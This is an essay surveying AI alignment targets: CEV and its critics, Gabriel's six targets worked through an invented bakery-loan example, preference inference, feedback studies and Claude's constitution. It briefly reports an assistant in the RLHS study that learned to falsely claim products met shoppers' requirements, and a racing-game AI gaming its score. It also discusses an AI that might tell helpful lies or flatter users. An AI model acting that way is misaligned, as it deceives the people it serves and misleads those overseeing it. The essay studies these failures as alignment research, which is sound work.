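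Yudkowsky later proposed a further safeguard. The AI would also extrapolate the volition of the project's contributors, which could accept or reject humanity's CEV but not edit it. After a rejection, the AI would extrapolate humanity's volition again, leaving out any part of people's decision-making that would ignore everyone else's welfare if it had unchecked power. The contributors' extrapolated volition would then vote on this second version, and if it rejected that too, the AI would shut down. This could prevent the torture, but it gives the contributors a veto that nobody else has, even though the 2004 essay held that programmers don't deserve a larger vote than others.

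Counting the strength of people's wishes gives a minority some protection, since a few people who care intensely about animals could outweigh many who care little either way. It can also give a malicious minority too much power. Yudkowsky had recommended a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which representatives of different views bargain. In a 2023 note added to the Arbital article, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in Bostrom's original version, which lets a randomly chosen representative decide everything if bargaining fails.

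Suppose that if bargaining over the future fails, a randomly chosen person decides it, and that 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. If the others value a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and hell at −100, their expected value when bargaining fails is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01. They would do better to give up the entire future in exchange for not being tortured. Yudkowsky agreed that this rules out a random dictator as the starting point for bargaining. He added that anyone who can't reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't smart enough to implement CEV.

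### Who counts, and how?

Yudkowsky hoped to hand the moral decisions to humanity. Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, replies that designers must make some of them first. They have to decide whose views count, how to measure those views, and how to combine them. The procedure could revise these choices later, but only the people already included would take part. Baum compares this to women's suffrage in countries where men voted to give women the vote.

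Baum argues that each choice about whose volition to include could greatly change the outcome, though he doesn't say which choices are correct. About a quarter of living people are under fifteen, and future generations could vastly outnumber everyone alive. Animals can suffer but can't tell us what they want. Sophisticated AIs might deserve a say too, but they could copy themselves until they outvoted everyone else.

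On Arbital, Yudkowsky proposes extrapolating the volitions of all living humans, including young children, and letting the result decide whether to protect or include anyone else. He argues that if we ought to care about animals, we would presumably realize this on reflection, whereas extrapolated animals might have preferences we would regret including. He notes that the same reasoning would allow the AI's builders to extrapolate only themselves. He replies that living people can object to the project or withdraw their support, and that ignoring the powerless would be unkind.

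A commenter on the article doubts that this settles the matter. A rich person could propose weighting people by their present influence, and a parent of many children could propose including future generations. Equal weights would also greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Including every living human is a reasonable choice, but it depends on a principle of fairness that, as Baum says, the designers must supply.

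Measurement raises similar problems. Baum cites 41 studies of how much people discount future gains and losses, with estimated annual rates from −6%, at which the future matters more than the present, to infinity, at which the future doesn't matter at all. A defender of CEV can reply that extrapolation is meant to resolve such inconsistencies, but Baum doubts that the results would always be an improvement. The philosopher David Benatar, for example, reasoned carefully from plausible premises to the conclusion that people should stop having children. Most people would consider that conclusion worse than the common sense he presumably started with. Baum also questions the condition about growing up together, because groups are prone to conformity and favoritism, and philosophers have done much of their best work alone.

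Combining views by strength requires comparing how strongly different people hold them. This becomes impossible if two people hold opposing values that neither would trade for anything. In the illustration above, both values would have infinite strength, and the sum would be undefined. The designers could cap the strength of every view, but that would misrepresent what these two people believe.

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could bias an AI that follows society's values by manipulating those values before the AI collects them. CEV may be less vulnerable to this than a system that copies present opinions, since people who knew more might reject beliefs they got from propaganda. But any manipulation that survives extrapolation could still bias the AI.

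### Which improved version of you?

Fred's case makes extrapolation look easier than it is, because Fred already wants the diamond and the AI only has to correct his belief about how to get it. In *On the limits of idealized values*, Carlsmith (2021) suspects that much of the appeal of idealization comes from cases like this. But people's values are mostly a jumble of conflicting attitudes, and idealizing them requires choosing which attitudes win.

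Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods but regularly turns altruists into egoists. If it would do this to you, does your improved self read it? You might call the book brainwashing before reading it, but you would call it an insight afterward. We can't settle the question by asking which view is correct, because on the theory he is examining, what is valuable for you depends on what your improved self ends up wanting. The order in which you read things might also affect your values, so that two equally well-informed versions of you would have different ones.

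Full information might also turn you into something you can't understand. Carlsmith pictures "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, who wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny machines. Galaxy Joe can't explain why, and admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious. He says it would be a terrible mistake for Carlsmith to create a world of happy puppies instead, and Carlsmith doesn't know whether to believe him.

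CEV has a partial answer to galaxy Joe. His wish for the patterns of light is a long-distance volition, so under Yudkowsky's original rules the AI would need very strong agreement before creating them. But a designer has to decide how quickly trust in a volition should fall with distance, and Yudkowsky was unsure whether those rules belonged in the initial dynamic.

We could let people choose the procedure themselves, which CEV partly does by asking who we wish we were. Carlsmith replies that people are often torn about that too. If we ask their improved selves instead, we must first decide how to improve them. An improved self's approval of the process that produced it is not enough, since a brainwashed person might approve of the brainwashing. Yudkowsky saw the danger of circularity and proposed starting with relatively clear improvements, such as knowing more. The improved person could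 then say what wisdom is, and the AI could extrapolate toward that. This avoids the circularity, but people who start in different ways may still reach different endpoints. Yudkowsky accepted that several endpoints might each be best by its own standards, and was content with any that was a good place to live.

Carlsmith considers a similar reply in defense of idealization. Perhaps most reasonable procedures lead to roughly the same values, and even if they don't, most of your improved selves may still agree on a good deal. For example, few of them would want to eat as many bricks as possible. Such agreement is enough to guide an AI that acts only where the procedures agree, but where they disagree, choosing a procedure means choosing the values it leads to.

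### The old objections to ideal advisers

In *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) consider whether Sobel's objections to full-information accounts also apply to CEV for a single person. They suggest simulating many versions of the person, extrapolated from different starting times and along different paths, and having some of them vote and trade in a parliament. No single version would then have to know every life from the inside. The parliament would still need voting rules, and Carlsmith doubts that anyone can identify the best ones without making value judgments.

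In a comment on the article, Yudkowsky stresses that CEV has a practical purpose. If someone is about to drink a glass of bleach that they think is water, an accurate model of them predicts that they will drink it. An AI can separate the person's values from their beliefs, replace their belief about the glass with its own knowledge, and work out that they would want water. Another commenter observes that philosophers like Railton were trying to define a person's good, while CEV only needs a useful approximation of it, although some of the criticisms may also apply to CEV.

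This helps with Sobel's demand for a verdict on every pair of lives, since an AI can leave hard cases open. But Yudkowsky can't rely on it entirely, because on Arbital he also defends extrapolated volition as an account of what a person means by "right", and the philosophical objections apply directly to that account.

Yudkowsky answers some of these objections in the same comment. Sobel had argued that an idealized adviser, used to a far better existence, might think the actual person better off dead. Yudkowsky traces this to the known human tendency to feel losses about twice as strongly as equal gains, which would make the adviser experience the person's ordinary life as a terrible loss. An extrapolated volition that judged outcomes consistently, and understood how the actual person would experience them, wouldn't make that mistake.

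Yudkowsky has more trouble with the objection that some lives can be understood only from the inside. He doesn't want the AI to adopt the outlook of every life it considers, because a version of him addicted to heroin would think heroin was wonderful. He also doesn't want it to simulate people in such detail that it creates new conscious beings. The AI therefore has to judge experiences without having them, and he admits he has no good idea how it could. So CEV also faces the first-kiss problem, at least when a choice depends on what an unfamiliar life would feel like.

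### Rules that volition could not override

In *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) agree with Yudkowsky that AI shouldn't simply follow people's present preferences. But they object that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because in CEV, right and wrong depend only on what humanity would want. They want AI to aim for competence, meaning that it solves people's problems, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. People's differing values would guide it only within those limits.

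Kazeev and Phan point out that CEV already depends on accuracy and competence, because an AI must get the facts right to work out what people would want if they knew more. But CEV doesn't depend on honesty in the same way. A doctor who exaggerates their confidence in a treatment can make patients more likely to keep taking it. If extrapolated humanity approved of such helpful lies, an AI following CEV would tell them, whereas Kazeev and Phan's AI would not. It could choose what to emphasize and break bad news gradually, as an honest doctor might, but it couldn't say anything it believed to be false.

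Their main argument for the limits is that almost any goal is easier to achieve with accurate information, honest communication and predictable laws. We can also test an AI's accuracy now, which is a strong practical advantage because nobody can compare CEV's output with what an idealized humanity would really want. The argument is weaker as a reason to overrule extrapolated humanity, because honesty usually helps people reach their goals but may sometimes get in the way, as it is supposed to in the case of the helpful lie.

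Critics could also call the limits a product of Western culture. Kazeev and Phan answer that each limit can be judged by a standard that doesn't depend on people's preferences. For instance, a statement is accurate if it matches the facts and honest if it matches what the AI believes. But a standard for measuring honesty doesn't show that honesty should always take priority, and Kazeev and Phan concede that committing to such standards is itself a choice made within a tradition. Yudkowsky would presumably object to fixing that choice in advance, for the same reason he refused to write a bill of rights. Kazeev and Phan accept the risk that extrapolated humanity would have chosen differently, because the alternative is an AI that may deceive people whenever it concludes that their better selves would approve.

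## Should an AI follow instructions, informed preferences or something else?

Kazeev and Phan want to limit what an AI does for people, regardless of what those people would want on reflection. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind, had already argued for limits after comparing six alignment targets, or things an AI could follow. Gabriel begins with one person's instructions and explains at each step why the target isn't enough.

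An invented case shows how the targets differ. Maya wants to open a bakery and asks an AI assistant to praise her business plan, which she will send to a lender tomorrow. She predicts sales of $200,000 a year and costs of $150,000, but she has entered her rent of $6,000 a month as $6,000 a year. Her costs would really be $216,000, so the bakery would lose $16,000 a year instead of making $50,000. Neither she nor the lender has noticed the mistake.

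### Six targets and one business plan

An AI that follows *instructions* does what the user tells it to do, so it would praise the plan. Gabriel objects that people's literal instructions often miss what they want, as King Midas discovered when everything he touched turned to gold. Similarly, an AI that researchers trained to maximize its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

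An AI that follows *expressed intentions* does what the user means. Maya means to get a loan, so the assistant would write for the lender and emphasize her ability to repay. It might also correct the rent, assuming she intended the plan to be accurate, but it couldn't be sure of that from her request. Gabriel thinks it is worth teaching AI to understand intentions, which requires a good grasp of language and culture. But people can intend something harmful, or intend something only because they have their facts wrong. A fast AI would also face many choices that nobody had formed an intention about.

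An AI that follows *revealed preferences* does what the user's behavior suggests they prefer. If Maya usually fixes mistakes when someone points them out, the assistant would mention the rent. If she ignores criticism and keeps returning to whoever flatters her, it would flatter her. One advantage is that an AI can observe behavior, though people's everyday choices are a poor guide to what they would want in an emergency. Gabriel also doubts that revealed preferences deserve so much authority. People choose things that harm them out of ignorance or addiction, and some want to control how others live. People who have had few opportunities may have learned to want less than they deserve.

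An AI that follows *informed preferences* does what the user would want if they were rational and informed. Maya would almost certainly want to know about the rent before the lender sees the plan, so the assistant would tell her.

An AI that follows the user's *interests* does what is objectively best for them. Gabriel has in mind goods such as health, security, education and relationships, which most people agree are important. Suppose Maya learns about the rent and still wants to borrow, because she would rather fail at running a bakery than never try. An AI that followed her informed preferences would help her apply with the correct figures, but one that followed her interests might try to talk her out of the loan because she could lose her home.

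So far the lender has mattered only if Maya cares about it. Suppose she would gain even if the bakery failed, because she could pay herself a salary for a year and leave the lender with the loss. Hiding the error might then be in her interest, and she might want to hide it even when fully informed. An AI that follows *values* does what it morally ought to do, as defined by an individual or society, and could refuse for the lender's sake. Gabriel similarly notes that theft can be in someone's interest even though they have no right to steal. Values can also cover things that a user's preferences and interests leave out, such as the welfare of animals and future generations.

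### Why not stop at informed preferences?

Nobody can observe what Maya would want if she were informed, so an AI has to start from the preferences it can observe and correct them. Gabriel compares this correction to applying a lens or filter. Correcting the rent figure is easy, because nearly everyone who applies for a loan wants their figures to add up. Correction is harder when the AI can't tell a mistake from an unusual preference.

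*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the model that AI researchers most often use to infer preferences from choices. In this model, the probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to exp(β × U), where U is the option's expected utility to them and β measures how reliably they choose what they prefer. If β is 0, they choose at random. Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0, and β is 2. The odds of choosing the first are then exp(2) to exp(0), or about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 88%.

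But the odds are the same if the utilities are −1 and 0 and β is −2, which would mean the person prefers the second option and reliably chooses the wrong one. The choices alone can't rule out this absurd-sounding explanation, and Tan and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that favoring simpler explanations doesn't reliably rule it out either. An AI therefore needs assumptions about which choices are mistakes before it can correct any of them.

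Even perfectly correcting people's preferences for missing information and poor reasoning would leave some harmful ones. Gabriel cites Hume's view that someone can be fully informed and reason well about means while having any goal, including harming themselves or others. Railton could accept cruel desires as part of someone's good, but an AI that acts on people's desires needs some further limit. Philosophers such as Kant and Derek Parfit hold that rationality itself rules out certain goals, but they disagree about which ones, so Gabriel doesn't rely on this view.

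### Finding principles that people can share

People disagree about values too. Gabriel argues that even someone who discovered the true moral theory couldn't expect to convince everyone with evidence and argument, so building that theory into a powerful AI would impose it on people who weren't convinced. He therefore looks for fair principles that people could endorse despite their different moral beliefs, and considers three ways of finding them.

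One approach is to look for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people accept the same principles for different reasons. Gabriel's main candidate is human rights. Some people support them because they consider life sacred, and others because rights have reduced violence. But the rights with the widest support mostly forbid harming people, so they would give an assistant little guidance on many ordinary requests. Also, philosophers and lawyers developed human rights mainly to govern how states treat people, and it isn't obvious how they apply to an AI.

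Apparent agreement can also hide disagreement. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics documents that agreed on principles such as fairness and transparency but interpreted them very differently. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) found something similar in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, which analyzed how 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries said an AI should behave. Of these workers, 49% asked for truthfulness, the only value that more than a quarter requested. But some of those who asked for it wanted sources, others wanted expert opinion, and a few wanted unpopular views. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale treat the answers, which averaged 40 words, as "top of mind" preferences. People might agree more if they were better informed, but the survey can't show this.

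Another method is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, in which people imagine choosing principles for AI without knowing their own position in society or moral beliefs. Unlike Railton's idealization, which adds information so that people can judge what is good for them, the veil removes information so that they can't favor themselves. Someone who didn't know whether they would be Maya or the lender would have little reason to approve of an assistant that helped either deceive the other. Gabriel expects people behind the veil to choose safety and probably some human control. He suggests more tentatively that they might require AI to benefit the worst-off.

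The remaining method is *social choice*, which combines people's actual views by a rule or a vote. Gabriel mentions Yudkowsky's CEV in this connection. Combining views can fail even when each person's views are consistent. Suppose three people rank honesty, kindness and obedience as priorities for an AI:

- Ana puts honesty first, kindness second and obedience third.
- Ben puts kindness first, obedience second and honesty third.
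- Cleo puts obedience first, honesty second and kindness third.

Suppose three people rank honesty, kindness and obedience. Two prefer honesty to kindness, two prefer kindness to obedience, and two prefer obedience to honesty, so majority voting gives no stable ranking. Kenneth Arrow and later theorists proved that every rule for combining rankings violates some condition that seems reasonable. Gabriel still sees an advantage in voting over the veil of ignorance, because people have actually endorsed the result of a vote, while the veil shows only what they would endorse.

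He suggests combining the three methods, but warns against tying AI too closely to present morality, since earlier societies accepted serious injustices. So idealization still has a role. If people may be wrong about the principles they now endorse, it matters what they would endorse if they knew more.

### Are preferences the wrong place to start?

Tan and colleagues think that AI researchers rely too heavily on preferences of any kind. They argue that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, so an AI that learns only the preferences doesn't learn why people have them. Maya might want the loan because she values independence, but she might also value her family's security and have no common scale for comparing the two. A utility function requires such a scale. Her preferences may also change over time or conflict from one setting to another, and then it is unclear what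 it would mean for an AI to satisfy them.

Tan and colleagues argue that each AI system should follow standards suited to its social role and negotiated by everyone with a stake in the system. On this view, a business adviser should check Maya's figures because that is part of the job, whether or not she would want it. A translation system given the same plan might have no such duty. This approach avoids inferring an entire set of preferences, but people still have to decide what makes a good adviser. Part of the answer may be that good advisers tell clients what they would want to know, in which case informed preferences would still play a smaller role.

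*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) raises a different problem: AI systems help form the preferences that designers want them to follow. Suppose Maya spends a year using an assistant that praises all her plans. She may come to expect praise and lose patience with criticism. The assistant would then satisfy her preferences better than before, partly because it had changed them. Railton worried that merely informing people might disturb their desires, but this assistant changes Maya's desires without informing her of anything.

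Kanwal and Tran propose that an AI should promote a person's well-being only within certain constraints. One, reflective endorsement, is that the person shouldn't look back and wish things had gone differently. That isn't enough, because someone flattered for a year might be glad of every compliment, so they also limit how far and how fast the AI may change someone's preferences, compared with how they would have changed otherwise. The other constraints require the AI not to make people's factual beliefs less accurate, not to set their immediate wants against their deeper commitments, and to keep their options open when it is unsure what they want.

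The limit on influence applies to the sum of differences over time. Suppose we rate Maya's openness to criticism from 0 to 10. With a human adviser it would stay at 6, but with the assistant we expect it to be 5, 4 and 3 in three successive months. The differences are 1, 2 and 3, which add up to 6, so the assistant fails if the limit is 4. But if we compare it with friends who flatter her just as much, the differences are all 0 and it passes. Kanwal and Tran leave the comparison, the measure and the limit open, and acknowledge that choosing them involves value judgments. They also point out that using no intervention as the comparison would be a mistake when someone's existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

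### Training on better-informed judgments

Developers often train assistants by *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), in which people compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. Training can therefore reward answers that make people too optimistic. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a remedy called hindsight simulation, which shows raters the likely consequences of an answer before they judge it.

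In the main experiment, an assistant advised shoppers choosing among three products. Each shopper had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but only the assistant could see all the features. During training, a larger language model played the shopper, chose whether to buy, and judged which of two conversations was better. It made these judgments immediately for one assistant, and for the other only after receiving information about how the purchase turned out. The assistant trained on immediate judgments learned to claim that products met requirements when they didn't.

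Liang and colleagues then tested the two assistants with 200 people. They scored a decision as 0 if the person bought nothing and −1 if the product didn't meet the requirement. Otherwise the score was the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, so buying a $500 television when a $400 one would do scored 0.8. They measured regret by whether buyers chose to return the product.

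| Average result | Assistant trained on immediate judgments | Assistant trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Decision score | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Shoppers were about equally satisfied with the two assistants until they learned what they had bought. Rating an assistant in hindsight helps because the simulated result of buying a given product doesn't depend on what the assistant told the shopper, so the assistant no longer gets a better rating by exaggerating. This is true even if the simulation contains mistakes, though they can still make a rating wrong.

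The raters were still far from fully informed. They learned only how one purchase turned out, and because the experimenters had assigned the requirements, the study couldn't test whether anyone was right to want 8K resolution. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that longer chains of consequences would need more elaborate simulations. A simulation of Maya's bakery might predict that she would default on the loan, but conveying what running a failing bakery would be like would be much harder. Sobel doubted that anyone could have that kind of knowledge about every life open to them.

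Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, tried to improve people's judgments through reflection instead of new facts. In their first study, 21 participants considered whether a character who picked apples on a small grid treated its neighbors respectfully. After each participant commented on a few examples, a language model guessed which features mattered to them, suggested others to consider, and asked for a response. It also asked about the example whose classification was most uncertain. Finally, it used the whole conversation to predict the participant's judgments of new examples.

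The predictions were 68% accurate, compared with 59% for a similar procedure without the reflective discussion and 50% for guessing. In a second study, nine participants considered dilemmas in which a self-driving car had to choose whom to endanger. Accuracy was 65% with the discussion and 53% without it.

Blair and colleagues also compared their method with small neural networks that learned only from participants' labels. The reflective method used four examples from each participant in the apple study and six in the car study, while the networks used 30. In the apple study, networks trained separately for each participant reached 59%, and one trained on everyone's labels reached 48%. In the car study, where participants agreed more, the best separate networks reached 79% and the best shared one reached 77%, both well above the reflective method. Reflection therefore seems most useful when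 people disagree and an AI has few examples to learn from.

Blair and colleagues counted a prediction as correct if it matched the participant's own judgment after the conversation, so these accuracy figures don't show that reflection improved anyone's judgments. Some participants changed their idea of respect when the model suggested a feature they hadn't considered. They may have discovered what they already cared about, or the model may have given them a new preference, as Kanwal and Tran would expect.

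### Reflection in Claude's constitution

Some developers also write down what they want an assistant to follow. In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which it uses to train its Claude models, though it warns that their behavior may not always match the document. *Claude's Constitution* rejects "naive instruction-following" as an account of helpfulness. It says Claude should consider what users ask for, the goals behind the request and the standards users leave unstated, while respecting their autonomy and caring about their long-term well-being. This approach combines several of Gabriel's targets.

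Askell and colleagues use informed preferences mainly to limit how Claude treats people. They accept reliance on Claude that a user "would endorse on reflection". Someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it, but the case is different if they have said they want to improve their skills. Similarly, they define deception as trying to create false beliefs that a person hasn't consented to and wouldn't consent to if they understood what was happening. Applying these tests requires much less than full information, because Claude only has to judge whether a person would object to a particular kind of treatment.

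Claude can avoid imposing its own idea of what is good for someone by drawing on what people have learned about being a good influence in another person's life. Askell and colleagues observe that people generally see flattery and manipulation as harmful and moralizing as disrespectful.

If Maya asked Claude whether her plan was good, it should tell her about the rent, because the constitution rules out even white lies and encourages Claude to volunteer information that users would want. If she still wanted to borrow, Claude could express concern but should respect her decision. It could also write a persuasive pitch with the correct figures, since Askell and colleagues don't count persuasive writing on request as lying. Hiding the error from the lender is different, because under the constitution Claude should generally put ethics above helpfulness and weigh harm to third parties.

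These priorities resemble Gabriel's proposal to follow people's wishes within moral limits. But Gabriel also wanted a fair way of choosing the limits. Anthropic chose Claude's limits itself, with comments from outside reviewers and contributions from several Claude models, and most Claude users had no say.
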